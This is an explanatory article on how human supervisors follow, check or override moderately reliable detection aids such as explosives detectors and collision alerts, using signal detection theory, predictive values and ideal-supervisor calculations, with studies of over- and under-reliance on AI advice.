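# How human supervisors rely on or override moderately reliable detection aids

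## What detection aids do and how their errors are counted

A detection aid is a machine that indicates whether something is present, such as a bomb in a bag, a tumour on a scan, or two aircraft on a collision course. What it is built to detect is called the signal. An alarm means the signal is present, and silence means it is absent. The person who receives this result, called the supervisor, may check the underlying evidence before accepting it and is responsible for the decision either way. Aids make mistakes, and a supervisor rarely knows in advance which results are wrong. Most of what researchers know about how people cope with this comes from human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together.

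An airport baggage screener supervises a detection aid. When an X-ray image of a cabin bag appears, an explosives detector draws a red frame around any area that might contain explosive material, and the screener decides whether the frame is right. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested professional screeners in a simulator, where they had 15 seconds to click "OK" or "NOT OK". At a real checkpoint, a suspicious bag goes on to secondary screening, where a colleague tests it for traces of explosives or opens it. The detector is designed to find only explosives, but the screener must also find guns and knives, so a bag with a red frame around something harmless may still contain a knife.

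Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, described supervisory control as work in which a person starts, monitors and adjusts a process that otherwise runs automatically. They saw its key feature as an intelligent computer that stands between the person and the process, much as a knowledgeable member of staff might. Their examples included power plants and aircraft, where the computer controls the process. An explosives detector doesn't control anything, so using one counts as supervisory control only in the broad sense that the detector processes raw data for someone who then has to act.

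Machines can take over different amounts of the work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a scheme with four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation on how operators respond to detection aids, places these aids in the second stage. At the checkpoint, the X-ray machine acquires the image, the detector analyses it, and the screener chooses what to do. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, describe another procedure, called automated decision, in which every bag with an alarm goes straight to secondary search without a screener ruling on the alarm first. The same detector can be used in either procedure and is equally good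 in both, but in automated decision the machine chooses the action instead of the screener.

### The four outcomes

An alarm is a hit if the signal is present and a false alarm if it is not. Silence is a miss if the signal is present and a correct rejection if it is not. In Schuler's example, 40 of 100 cases contain a signal, so the base rate, or the share of cases with a signal, is 40 percent.

| | Signal present | Signal absent | Total |
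|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 hits | 24 false alarms | 56 |
| Silence | 8 misses | 36 correct rejections | 44 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The columns describe the detector. It catches 32 of 40 signals, a hit rate of 0.80, and it alarms on 24 of the 60 harmless cases, a false alarm rate of 0.40. The rows describe something else, namely how far one can believe each verdict. Of 56 alarms, 32 are true, which gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.57. Of 44 silences, 36 are justified, which gives a negative predictive value (NPV) of 0.82. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the aid gets right, is 32 plus 36 out of 100, or 0.68. (Schuler's printed sum has 24 where 36 belongs, but the answer is correct.)

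An engineer measures hit rates by column, using a test set of known bombs and known harmless bags. A screener knows only the row, which is whether there is a red frame, and has to work out which column the bag belongs in. Supervisors therefore need predictive values, which are calculated by row.

Signal detection theory, the statistical framework behind these terms, adds two numbers that describe the detector alone. Suppose the machine reduces each case to a single score for the strength of the evidence. Cases with a signal tend to score higher than cases without one, but the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the score above which the machine alarms. If both curves have the same normal shape, the two rates in the table are enough to recover the sensitivity:

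d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and Schuler puts near-perfect detection at about 5, so this is a fairly weak detector. The index c gives the position of the criterion and is minus one half of the sum of the same two z-values, in this case −0.29. A negative c means the detector is liberal, or inclined to alarm, and a positive c means it is conservative.

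Raising d′ requires better sensors or algorithms, while changing a setting is enough to move the criterion. But moving the criterion reduces one type of error by increasing the other. With d′ fixed at 1.09, a machine set to catch 90 percent of signals will also alarm on about 57 percent of harmless cases. If it is set to alarm on only 10 percent of harmless cases, it will catch about 43 percent of signals.

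Two aids can be equally accurate but differ in how many misses and false alarms they make. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), gave student pilots an alert for approaching aircraft, with a neutral criterion in one experiment and a liberal one in the next. Each version dealt with 80 aircraft, 46 of them on a conflicting course. The neutral version made 10 misses and 10 false alarms, and the liberal version made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. Both versions were therefore 75 percent accurate. When the alert stayed silent, it was correct 71 percent of the time in the neutral version and 82 percent in the liberal version.

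### What happens when signals are rare

In Schuler's example, a signal was present in 40 of 100 cases. Few supervisors outside a laboratory see signals that often. If the base rate drops to 1 percent and the detector keeps its hit rate of 0.80 and false alarm rate of 0.40, the counts over 10,000 cases are as follows.

| | Base rate 40% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 3,200 | 80 |
| Misses | 800 | 20 |
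| False alarms | 2,400 | 3,960 |
| Correct rejections | 3,600 | 5,940 |
| PPV | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| NPV | 0.82 | 0.997 |
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The supervisor now gets 4,040 alarms, of which 80 are true. That is about 2 percent, against 57 percent before. Accuracy has barely moved.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, explains why. An alarm multiplies the odds of a signal by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, which for this detector is 0.80 / 0.40 = 2, so every alarm doubles the odds. If they start at 40 to 60, they rise to 80 to 60, or a 57 percent probability of a signal. If they start at 1 to 99, they rise to only 2 to 99, and a signal remains very unlikely. Silence multiplies the odds by 0.20 / 0.60, cutting them to a third.

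Accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, weighted by how often signals and harmless cases occur. When nearly all cases are harmless, accuracy is close to the correct rejection rate, here 60 percent, and the hit rate has little effect on it. At this base rate, a machine that never alarmed would be 99 percent accurate, even though it would miss every signal.

Experimenters have produced this effect deliberately. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) described a simulated chemical plant whose detector had a d′ of 1.09 and a c of −0.29, the same values as in Schuler's table. Schuler reports that they changed only the base rate, which raised the detector's PPV from 0.10 to 0.90 and lowered its NPV from 0.98 to 0.41. These values imply that the base rate rose from about 5 to about 82 percent, while accuracy rose only from 0.61 to 0.76. Someone who knew the accuracy to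 within a few points would still not know whether to expect one in ten alarms to be true or nine in ten.

Two simulated explosives detectors show the same effect with more realistic numbers. The one that Huegli and colleagues used in 2022 caught 75 percent of bombs, gave false alarms on 9 percent of the other images and was 90 percent accurate. The one in the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues also caught 75 percent, gave false alarms on 7 percent and was 91 percent accurate. Although the detectors performed almost equally well, about 27 percent of alarms were true in the first study and 60 percent in the second, because bombs were in 4.2 percent of the images in the first and 12 percent in the second.

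Real checkpoints are far more extreme, because real bombs almost never turn up. According to Huegli and colleagues, state-of-the-art detectors for cabin bags have hit rates of 75 to 90 percent and false alarm rates of 6 to 20 percent. If one bag in a million held a bomb (a figure chosen only for illustration), a detector with a 90 percent hit rate and a 6 percent false alarm rate would raise about 67,000 false alarms for every true one. Airports artificially raise the base rate for all prohibited articles to about 2 to 4 percent by running covert tests and projecting stored pictures of threats onto the images of real bags. The projected threats also give screeners feedback on their performance, which *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes they would otherwise lack.

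Even with a hit rate of 99 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent (a d′ of about 4.65), half of a detector's alarms are false when the base rate is 1 percent. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV because danger is rare, and that operators often respond to such warnings slowly or not at all. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, likewise concluded that only a small proportion of collision alarms in cars will precede a real collision.

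A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor description of an aid. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* recommends d′ and PPV instead. In that study, screeners' willingness to act on alarms varied with PPV. The recommendation seems right, though anyone who has to decide what to do when the aid gives no alarm also needs the NPV.

### Moderate reliability

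Most studies nonetheless report accuracy, which they usually call reliability, so any comparison between them has to start with that measure. Moderate reliability means an accuracy of about 60 to 85 percent. This range is a convention, but it includes many of the settings that experimenters have chosen. For example, the studies that Schuler reviews include aids that were right 60, 67 and 75 percent of the time. The range also includes a threshold of about 70 percent, below which an aid does more harm than good, according to one pooled analysis.

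The same accuracy figure can mean different things in the laboratory and in the field. Experimenters raise the base rate, often to around one half, because waiting for rare signals would take too long. At that base rate, an accuracy of 75 percent depends equally on how well the machine detects signals and how well it passes harmless cases. When signals are very rare, accuracy is roughly 100 percent minus the false alarm rate. For the cabin-bag detectors, that is 80 to 94 percent, which puts some in the moderate range and others above it. For real bombs, all of them have a PPV close to zero.

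Detection aids are often only moderately reliable, partly because some signals closely resemble noise. Wickens and Colcombe defined a conflict as another aircraft coming within three nautical miles, and the hard cases were those that would pass at three miles or at four. Such cases are harder to classify further in advance, because it is less certain where the two flight paths will cross. The cockpit display they studied was meant to help pilots plan, so it had to warn earlier than the emergency collision-avoidance system. Waiting would make the prediction more accurate but leave the pilot less time to use it.

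Rare signals also lower accuracy through the designer's choice of criterion. A missed bomb usually does far more harm than an unnecessary search, so designers try to minimise misses, as Wiczorek and Meyer observe in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016). This leads to more false alarms on harmless cases, which are nearly all the cases when signals are rare. The detector with a d′ of 1.09, if set to catch 90 percent of signals, would be only 43 percent accurate at a base rate of 1 percent. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that well over half of the alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false.

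Detection aids can also make errors on unfamiliar cases. An aid's accuracy is measured on a particular mix of cases, and it can fall when a new type of laptop or a new way of hiding a bomb appears, even if the aid itself has not changed.

### Following, overriding and trusting

Dependence is the general term for following an aid, whichever verdict it gives. Joachim Meyer divided it into compliance and reliance. His experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested "a possible distinction" between the two as dimensions of users' trust in a warning system. His *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) presented them as two forms of response. This changed them from attitudes to behaviours, which are easier to count.

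Compliance is responding to an alarm as if a signal were present. Reliance is taking no action or precaution while the aid is silent. A screener who sends every bag with a red frame to secondary search complies fully. One who never looks for bombs in bags without a frame relies fully, even while still looking for guns and knives. The distinction matters because whether to comply depends on the aid's PPV, while whether to rely depends on its NPV. In Schuler's table, the PPV is 0.57 and the NPV is 0.82, so the supervisor has better grounds for trusting the aid when it is silent than when it gives an alarm. Findings conflict on whether people actually treat the two separately.

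Terminology varies here, and it can mislead. Many writers use "reliance" for any use of automation at all, including what Meyer would call compliance.

A supervisor can also cross-check, which means putting off the choice to look for more evidence, such as a photograph, a video feed or an inspection in person. Cross-checking removes some of the uncertainty, but it takes time and attention, and sometimes carries an explicit penalty. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, students saw a blurry image for one second together with the aid's output. They could then answer at once, or give up 2 points to see the image for another three seconds. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10.

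In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is overreliance on automation, from disuse, which is underusing it, and abuse, which is when designers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. They argued that disuse commonly results from false alarms, often because nobody considered the base rate when setting the trade-off between false alarms and misses. On this view, if a screener has stopped responding to red frames, the problem began with someone else's choice of threshold.

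Misuse is following a detection aid when one should not, and disuse is ignoring it when one should follow it. A screener who sends a bag to be searched after a false alarm has made no mistake if searching was the sensible response to that alarm, and a lucky guess against the aid does not show that overriding it was wise. Schuler describes one standard, from Dzindolet and colleagues, that compares the aid's accuracy with that of the person working alone. Under this standard, trusting a less accurate aid is misuse and distrusting a more accurate one is disuse. The standard treats the choice as all or nothing and relies on overall accuracy. An aid may be less accurate than its supervisor overall and still be worth trusting when it gives no alarm.

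Trust, unlike any of these, is an attitude toward a person or a machine. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define it as the attitude that the person or machine will help achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and a failure could hurt one. In their account, beliefs about the aid shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they do not. A supervisor may trust an aid but lack the time to use it, or find that using it is not worth the effort. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did, and Huegli and colleagues cite several studies in which trust and compliance were not strongly correlated.

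Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capabilities and may lead to misuse; distrust falls short of them and may lead to disuse. They also require specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions of a machine rather than to the whole machine. For a detection aid, the obvious division is between trust in its alarms and trust that nothing is there when it gives no alarm. A screener who learns that a detector is 90 percent accurate and concludes that nine in ten red frames mark a bomb trusts the alarms far too much; in the 2022 simulation, about one in four did.

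## What an ideal supervisor would do with an imperfect aid

To judge how well people use a detection aid, researchers need to know the best performance possible with it. They can use signal detection theory to calculate this for an ideal supervisor, who knows the base rate, the aid's hit and false alarm rates, and how serious each kind of error is, and who combines all of this with the evidence without making mistakes. Nobody works this way, but experimenters use the result as an upper limit against which to compare people's performance.

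An example shows how much better a supervisor and an aid could do together than alone. The supervisor has a d′ of 1.5 and works with the detector in Schuler's table (hit rate 0.80, false alarm rate 0.40, d′ 1.095 before rounding). The base rate is again 40 percent, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. Working alone with the best criterion, the supervisor catches 68 percent of signals, gives false alarms on 15 percent of harmless cases and is right about 78 percent of the time. The aid alone is right 68 percent of the time.

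### Adding two sources of evidence

Suppose the aid reports how strong its evidence is, instead of only alarming or staying silent. The supervisor then has two scores for each case, their own and the aid's. Put both on scales where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so that a signal raises the supervisor's score by d′H = 1.5 on average and the aid's by d′A = 1.095. The supervisor multiplies the scores by weights wH and wA and adds them up. A signal raises this sum by wH·d′H + wA·d′A. If the noise in one score is independent of the noise in the other, the standard deviation of the sum is √(wH² + wA²). The team's sensitivity is the first quantity divided by the second:

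d′team = (wH·d′H + wA·d′A) / √(wH² + wA²)

This fraction is largest when each weight is proportional to the d′ of its source. Substituting those weights gives

d′team = √(d′H² + d′A²) = √(1.5² + 1.095²) = 1.86

The formula is the same as for the longest side of a right-angled triangle, which is longer than either of the other sides but shorter than their sum. The team can therefore outperform its better member, but by less than adding their individual abilities would suggest.

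*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compares this optimal weighting with several cruder rules. Under uniform weighting, the supervisor weights both scores equally, and the team's d′ is (d′H + d′A)/√2. Under "best decides", the more sensitive of the two makes every decision. Under "coin flip", the supervisor accepts any verdict on which both agree and settles disagreements at random. Probability matching is similar, except that the supervisor defers to the aid with a probability equal to the aid's accuracy, here 68 percent. For the example pair, the rules compare as follows.

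| Rule | Team d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 1.86 | 83% |
| Uniform weighting | 1.83 | 83% |
| Best decides | 1.50 | 78% |
| Coin flip | 1.24 | 73% |
| Probability matching | 1.18 | 71% |

Uniform weighting does almost as well as the ideal here because the two sensitivities are fairly close, but it can hurt performance when the aid is worse. If the aid's d′ were 0.3, uniform weighting would give the team a d′ of 1.27, and the supervisor would do better alone. Uniform weighting helps this supervisor only if the aid's d′ is above about 0.62.

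The last two rules in the table perform worse than ignoring the aid, because a supervisor who follows them defers to the weaker detector in many disagreements. Probability matching comes last only because this aid is less accurate than its supervisor. Bartlett and McCarley gave people an aid that was right 93 percent of the time, and with an aid that accurate, probability matching beats the coin flip.

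### One criterion after alarms, another after silences

Most detection aids don't report a score. They give the same alarm for a case just above the threshold as for one far above it, so the supervisor loses some information. An ideal supervisor uses what remains by keeping two criteria, a lenient one after alarms and a strict one after silences. Bartlett and McCarley call this the contingent criterion model and credit it to Robinson and Sorkin (1985).

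It is easiest to state the criterion as a likelihood ratio, written β. This is how many times likelier the evidence must be with a signal than without one before the supervisor says "signal". If the two kinds of error are equally costly, then

β = (1 − p) / p

where p is the probability of a signal before the supervisor looks. Without an aid, p is the base rate of 0.40 and β is 1.5. After an alarm, p rises to the PPV of 0.57 and β falls to 0.75, so the supervisor should say "signal" even when the evidence points slightly the other way. After silence, p is 1 minus the NPV, or 0.18, and β rises to 4.5.

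*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement that sets out the remaining steps, converts each β into a position on the supervisor's evidence scale by dividing its natural logarithm by d′. The position is 0 where the two bell curves cross. Here the lenient criterion is at −0.19 and the strict one at 1.00, while the supervisor working alone would use 0.27. The next step is to read off from the bell curves how often the supervisor says "signal" in each of the four situations that the aid can create. Over 10,000 cases, this gives:

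| What the aid did | Cases | Supervisor says "signal" | Supervisor says "nothing there" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 3,200 | 2,646 | 554 |
| False alarm | 2,400 | 692 | 1,708 |
| Miss | 800 | 320 | 480 |
| Correct rejection | 3,600 | 143 | 3,457 |

The ideal supervisor is right in 8,131 cases, or about 81 percent, compared with 78 percent when working alone. Together, the supervisor and the aid have a hit rate of 0.74 and a false alarm rate of 0.14, for a d′ of 1.73. Overriding the aid is a normal part of ideal performance. This supervisor rejects 40 percent of alarms, and about a quarter of those rejections are mistakes.

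Three percentage points is a small gain, and Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, found that small gains are typical. They computed the best d′ that a person could reach with a yes/no aid, choosing the most favourable threshold for the aid each time. A person and an aid who each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, where graded evidence would allow 1.41. If the aid's d′ is only 0.5, the person rises from 1 to about 1.08. If the aid's is 2, the pair reaches about 2.06, and the person is hardly needed. The two gain most from each other when they are about equally good. Meyer and Kuchar also fitted a convenient approximation:

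d′team ≈ √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3·d′H·d′A)

For the example pair it gives 1.72, very close to the exact figure.

β also changes when one kind of error carries a larger penalty than the other. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) multiply (1 − p)/p by the payoff difference between a correct and an incorrect answer when no signal is present, divided by the same difference when a signal is present. Their participants inspected simulated factory products, 40 percent of which were defective. A correct answer earned 1 point, rejecting a good item lost 1 and accepting a defective one lost 2, so the differences were 2 points for good items and 3 for defective ones. The unaided criterion is then 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, because the larger penalty for misses exactly offsets the higher proportion of good items.

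The same calculation shows that people who are worse at the detection task should shift their cutoff further along the evidence scale in response to the aid, even though its verdict changes the odds by the same factor for everyone. For an aid with a d′ of 1, Douer and Meyer put the ideal distance between the two cutoffs at 1.6 for a person with a d′ of 1 and at 0.7 for a person with a d′ of 2.3.

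An ideal supervisor's responses to alarms and to silences are also independent of each other, as Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler note in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. If the supervisor learns that the aid misses more signals than expected but that its PPV (the share of its alarms that are correct) is unchanged, they become warier of silence and treat alarms as before.

### How an aid can do harm

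An ideal supervisor uses the best pair of criteria, one after alarms and one after silences. Setting the two equal would amount to ignoring the aid, so even a poor aid cannot lower the supervisor's average performance, as long as there is no penalty for looking at the evidence. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) bounds the ideal team's d′ between the higher of the two members' d′ values and the square root of the sum of their squares. The ideal supervisor gives a worse aid less weight, and *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, notes that the best strategy approaches ignoring the aid as its reliability goes to zero. Reliability has to mean sensitivity here, because a supervisor could perform perfectly by reversing the answers of an aid that was always wrong.

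So when people do worse with an aid than without one, something other than its inaccuracy must be involved. They may be giving it the wrong weight. Meyer and Kuchar represent trust by comparing the distance between the supervisor's two criteria with the ideal distance. In the example pair, a supervisor who gives the aid double weight acts as if an alarm multiplied the odds of a signal by four instead of two, and silence divided them by nine instead of three.

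| Weight given to the aid | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.1% |
| Half the ideal | 80.6% |
| Ideal | 81.3% |
| Twice the ideal | 79.4% |
| Three times the ideal | 75.9% |
| Follows the aid blindly | 68.0% |

A supervisor who gives this aid too little weight loses little, and at worst does no better than working alone. Giving it too much weight can lower performance by ten percentage points. Meyer and Kuchar found the same asymmetry for weak aids in general. The asymmetry is reversed for strong aids, where a person who gives too little weight to an aid much better than themselves makes the team perform worse than the aid would alone.

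The aid can also distract the supervisor enough to cancel its benefit. If reading and thinking about the aid's output lowered the supervisor's own d′ from 1.5 to 1.2, the pair would be right 78 percent of the time even with perfect weighting, about as often as the supervisor working without the aid.

A supervisor may also stop inspecting some cases. Suppose the one in the example inspects only the cases that trigger an alarm and assumes the rest contain no signal. Accuracy is then 79.5 percent, above the 78 percent for working alone. But the pair catches only 66 percent of signals, slightly fewer than the supervisor would catch without the aid. Whether this counts as harm depends on how serious a miss is.

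Operators of industrial alarm systems often look at the data only when something alerts them. Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed such systems in factories, cockpits and power plants in *Systems with Human Monitors*. Designers usually set an aid's threshold to optimise the aid's own detection and false alarm rates, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting will not give the best performance for the person and the aid together.

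The example pair shows why. If signals are present in 40 percent of cases, this detector is most accurate on its own when it catches 57 percent of signals and alarms on 18 percent of harmless cases. Its accuracy is then 72 percent, up from 68 percent at the liberal setting. But a supervisor who looks only after alarms never sees the other 43 percent of signals, and the pair's accuracy falls from 79.5 to 76 percent. The liberal setting is better for the pair because the supervisor can correct false alarms but not misses. However, it requires the supervisor to inspect 56 percent of cases instead of 34, so Sorkin and Woods recommended adjusting the aid to the operator's workload.

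If the supervisor inspects everything, the detector's threshold hardly matters. Moving it from the liberal setting to a neutral one raises the ideal pair's accuracy from 81.3 to 81.5 percent.

Skipping inspection can also be rational. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives an example in which someone must decide whether to treat a case. Treatment gains 3 in the 10 percent of cases that are severe, gains 1 in another 30 percent and loses 3 in the remaining 60 percent. Without AI, investigating is worthwhile. The resulting decisions are worth 0.36 per case on average, and subtracting 0.24 for the effort of investigating leaves 0.12. With an AI that identifies the severe cases perfectly, the decision-maker treats those, leaves the rest untreated and stops investigating. Decisions are now worth only 0.30, but the decision-maker is better off because they take no effort to reach. A patient or an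 employer who bears the results but not the effort would be worse off.

### When both make the same mistakes

All of these gains depend on the supervisor and the aid making their errors independently. That is, among cases with a signal, and separately among cases without one, the aid's score must not help predict the supervisor's. This is doubtful at an airport checkpoint, because the screener and the explosives detector both work from X-rays of the same bag, and a dense laptop may hide a bomb from both.

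If the noise in the two scores has a correlation of r, the best possible sensitivity with graded evidence becomes

d′team = √[(d′H² + d′A² − 2r·d′H·d′A) / (1 − r²)]

With r at 0, this is the earlier formula and gives 1.86 for the example pair. With r at 0.25 the figure is 1.67, and at 0.5 it is 1.55. At 0.73, which is the aid's d′ divided by the supervisor's, it is 1.50 and the aid contributes nothing. (Above that, the formula rises again, because the ideal supervisor could use the aid's score to subtract the noise they share. It is hard to imagine anyone doing this by eye.)

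Sorkin and Woods included partial correlation in their model. Meyer and Kuchar assumed independence and warned that this probably makes their estimates of the maximum benefit too high. Two aids with the same hit and false alarm rates can therefore differ in value. For example, a chemical sensor that errs on different bags from the screener would be more useful than an image analyser that errs on the same ones.

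### Follow, check or ignore

So far the supervisor has had free but imperfect evidence. In many jobs it is the other way round. The supervisor sees nothing beyond the alarm unless they stop what they are doing and check, and the check then settles the matter. Suppose a needless response costs 10, a missed signal costs 40 and a perfect check costs 3. For 100 alarms, the total costs are:

| PPV | Respond to all | Check all | Ignore all |
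|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 | 300 | 3,200 |
| 0.57 | 430 | 300 | 2,280 |
| 0.05 | 950 | 300 | 200 |

The supervisor should respond to alarms without checking at a PPV of 0.80, check them at 0.57 and ignore them at 0.05. Checking beats responding when the cost of a check, 3, is less than 10 × (1 − PPV), which happens when PPV is below 0.70. It beats ignoring when 3 is less than 40 × PPV, which happens when PPV is above 0.075. If a check costs 8 or more, checking is never worthwhile, and the supervisor should switch directly from ignoring to responding at a PPV of 0.20.

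Ignoring alarms can thus be rational, even when the supervisor knows that some are true. The cry-wolf effect, in which people respond more slowly or less often after many false alarms, is not in itself evidence of a mistake. Whether it is a mistake depends on how much worse a miss is than a check. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a check, an ideal supervisor would check even when only one alarm in 50,000 is true.

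The same cutoffs apply when the aid is silent, but the probability of a signal is then 1 minus the NPV. In Schuler's table that probability is 0.18, well above 0.075, so the supervisor should check after silence as well as after alarms. A supervisor who checks every case has no use for the aid, because when perfect checks are available, an aid is valuable only if its output can change what the supervisor does. The aid is also useless at a base rate of 1 percent, where an alarm raises the probability of a signal only to 2 percent and the supervisor should ignore it. At base rates in between, the aid can help. At 5 percent, for example, an alarm raises the probability to 9.5 percent, which justifies a check, and silence lowers it to 1.7 percent, which does not. The average cost per case falls from 2 without the aid to 1.66 with it.

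Schuler presents the general rule and credits it to a working paper by Jessie Yang, who chaired the dissertation committee. Let C be the cost of a check. The supervisor should check an alarm when

C / (value of a hit + cost of a miss) < PPV < 1 − C / (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)

Below this range the supervisor should ignore every alarm, and above it respond to every alarm. If all four values are equal and the penalty for a check is half of any one of them, the limits are 0.25 and 0.75. Schuler says that within the range the ideal supervisor complies at a rate equal to the PPV and otherwise cross-checks. The inequalities imply a slightly different rule, in which the supervisor checks every alarm and then acts on the true ones, whose share is the PPV. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a theoretical paper about research produced with AI, arrives at the same three bands,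 which it calls ignoring, verifying and trusting.

The rule can lead to surprising strategies, such as never checking the aid. Schuler's 125 participants flew a simulated drone, earning up to 10 points per trial for keeping a moving circle on target and up to 5 for correctly answering whether a threat was present. To check the aid, they had to leave the tracking display and look at four images. Schuler estimated that they lost 3.97 points per trial by doing so. The lower limit for checking is therefore 3.97/5 = 0.79 and the upper limit is 0.21. Since the lower limit is above the upper one, checking was never worthwhile. The best strategy was to report a threat after every alarm if the PPV was above 0.5, to ignore every alarm if it was below, and never to report a threat when the aid was silent. In three of the five groups the PPV was 0.18, 0.33 or 0.46, so an ideal participant in those groups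 would never have reported a threat. This is sensible only because missing a threat had no penalty beyond the lost points.

The estimate of 3.97 deserves some caution. Schuler compared tracking scores on trials where participants checked with scores on trials where they did not. Participants chose when to check, so the difference may partly reflect who checked, for instance if weaker trackers checked more often. The estimate is also an average, and for someone who lost less than 2.5 points per check, checking would have been the best response to alarms with a PPV near 0.5.

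### What the calculations leave out

The range of PPVs in which checking is worthwhile depends heavily on the assumption that the check is perfect. Suppose the check in the earlier example still costs 3 and never gives a false alarm, but finds only 80 percent of signals. Checking is then worthwhile only at PPVs between about 0.09 and 0.39, rather than between 0.075 and 0.70. At a PPV of 0.57, the supervisor should now respond without checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats checking as a matter of degree. A quick look finds the obvious errors, but finding the rest takes more work, such as redoing the calculation or consulting an expert. The supervisor therefore has to decide how thoroughly to check as well as whether to check.

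The ideal supervisor also knows the aid's predictive values from the start, whereas a real one often has to learn them from experience. After 20 alarms, an aid with a PPV of 0.57 will have given about 11 true ones, plus or minus two, and an aid with a PPV of 0.70, the cutoff for following blindly in the earlier example, about 14. Twenty alarms are too few to tell these two aids apart reliably, and they may take a long time to arrive where signals are rare. Learning the NPV is harder still if nobody tells the supervisor about misses.

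Meyer and Kuchar list further simplifications. They assume that an alarm does not change how well the supervisor sees the evidence, but they cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto whose data suggested that people's sensitivity may depend on whether an alarm is present, perhaps because they look more carefully after one. They also leave out workload. An aid that doesn't improve accuracy may still be worth having if it makes the job easier, and experienced operators may use alarms for other purposes, such as keeping track of what a plant is doing.

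Finally, the calculations assume that the supervisor and the organisation want the same thing. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who sees an AI's recommendation and an evaluator who sees whether the worker followed it. If only accuracy counts, the worker should switch to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own answer is lower than the AI's accuracy. A penalty for relying on AI lowers that cutoff. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time and the penalty is worth 10 percentage points of accuracy, the cutoff falls to 65 percent, so a worker who is 70 percent sure will keep their own answer. The organisation gets a less accurate decision even though the worker has weighed the AI's advice correctly.

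## How following and overriding are measured

The easiest measure to record is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the supervisor's final answer matches the aid's verdict. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI and found this measure in eight of them.

The agreement rate is a misleading measure of good judgement. Suppose an aid is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A supervisor who always knows the right answer agrees with it 70 times, but so does one who follows it in 70 cases chosen at random.

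| Supervisor | Follows correct verdict | Overrides correct verdict | Follows wrong verdict | Overrides wrong verdict | Agreement | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-knowing | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 100% |
| Random | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 70% | 58% |
| Always follows | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 70% |

With the same agreement rate, a supervisor could be right only 40 percent of the time, by accepting all 30 wrong verdicts and rejecting 30 correct ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) notes that the range of possible accuracy is widest when people follow an AI exactly as often as it is right, and narrows as they follow it more often. At 90 percent agreement with this aid, the supervisor can be right only 60 to 80 percent of the time.

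### Overriding a correct aid and accepting a wrong one

Experimenters who know the true answers can do better by counting correct and wrong verdicts separately. The share of wrong verdicts that people accept is usually called over-reliance, and the share of correct verdicts that they reject is called under-reliance. ("Reliance" has its broad sense here and covers alarms as well as silences.)

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 percent of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7 percent, for a total override rate of 30.5 percent. Under-reliance, the share of correct advice that they overrode, was therefore 28 percent, and over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that they followed, was 61 percent. Participants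 were right 64 percent of the time, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

The same experiment shows why one needs both rates. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict were right 61.8 percent of the time. Those who also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with written explanations, were right 66.9 percent of the time. They followed correct advice more often (77 percent of the time instead of 68), but they also followed wrong advice more often (65 percent instead of 56). Their accuracy rose mostly because they agreed more often with an AI that was right three times out of four, not because they spotted more of its errors.

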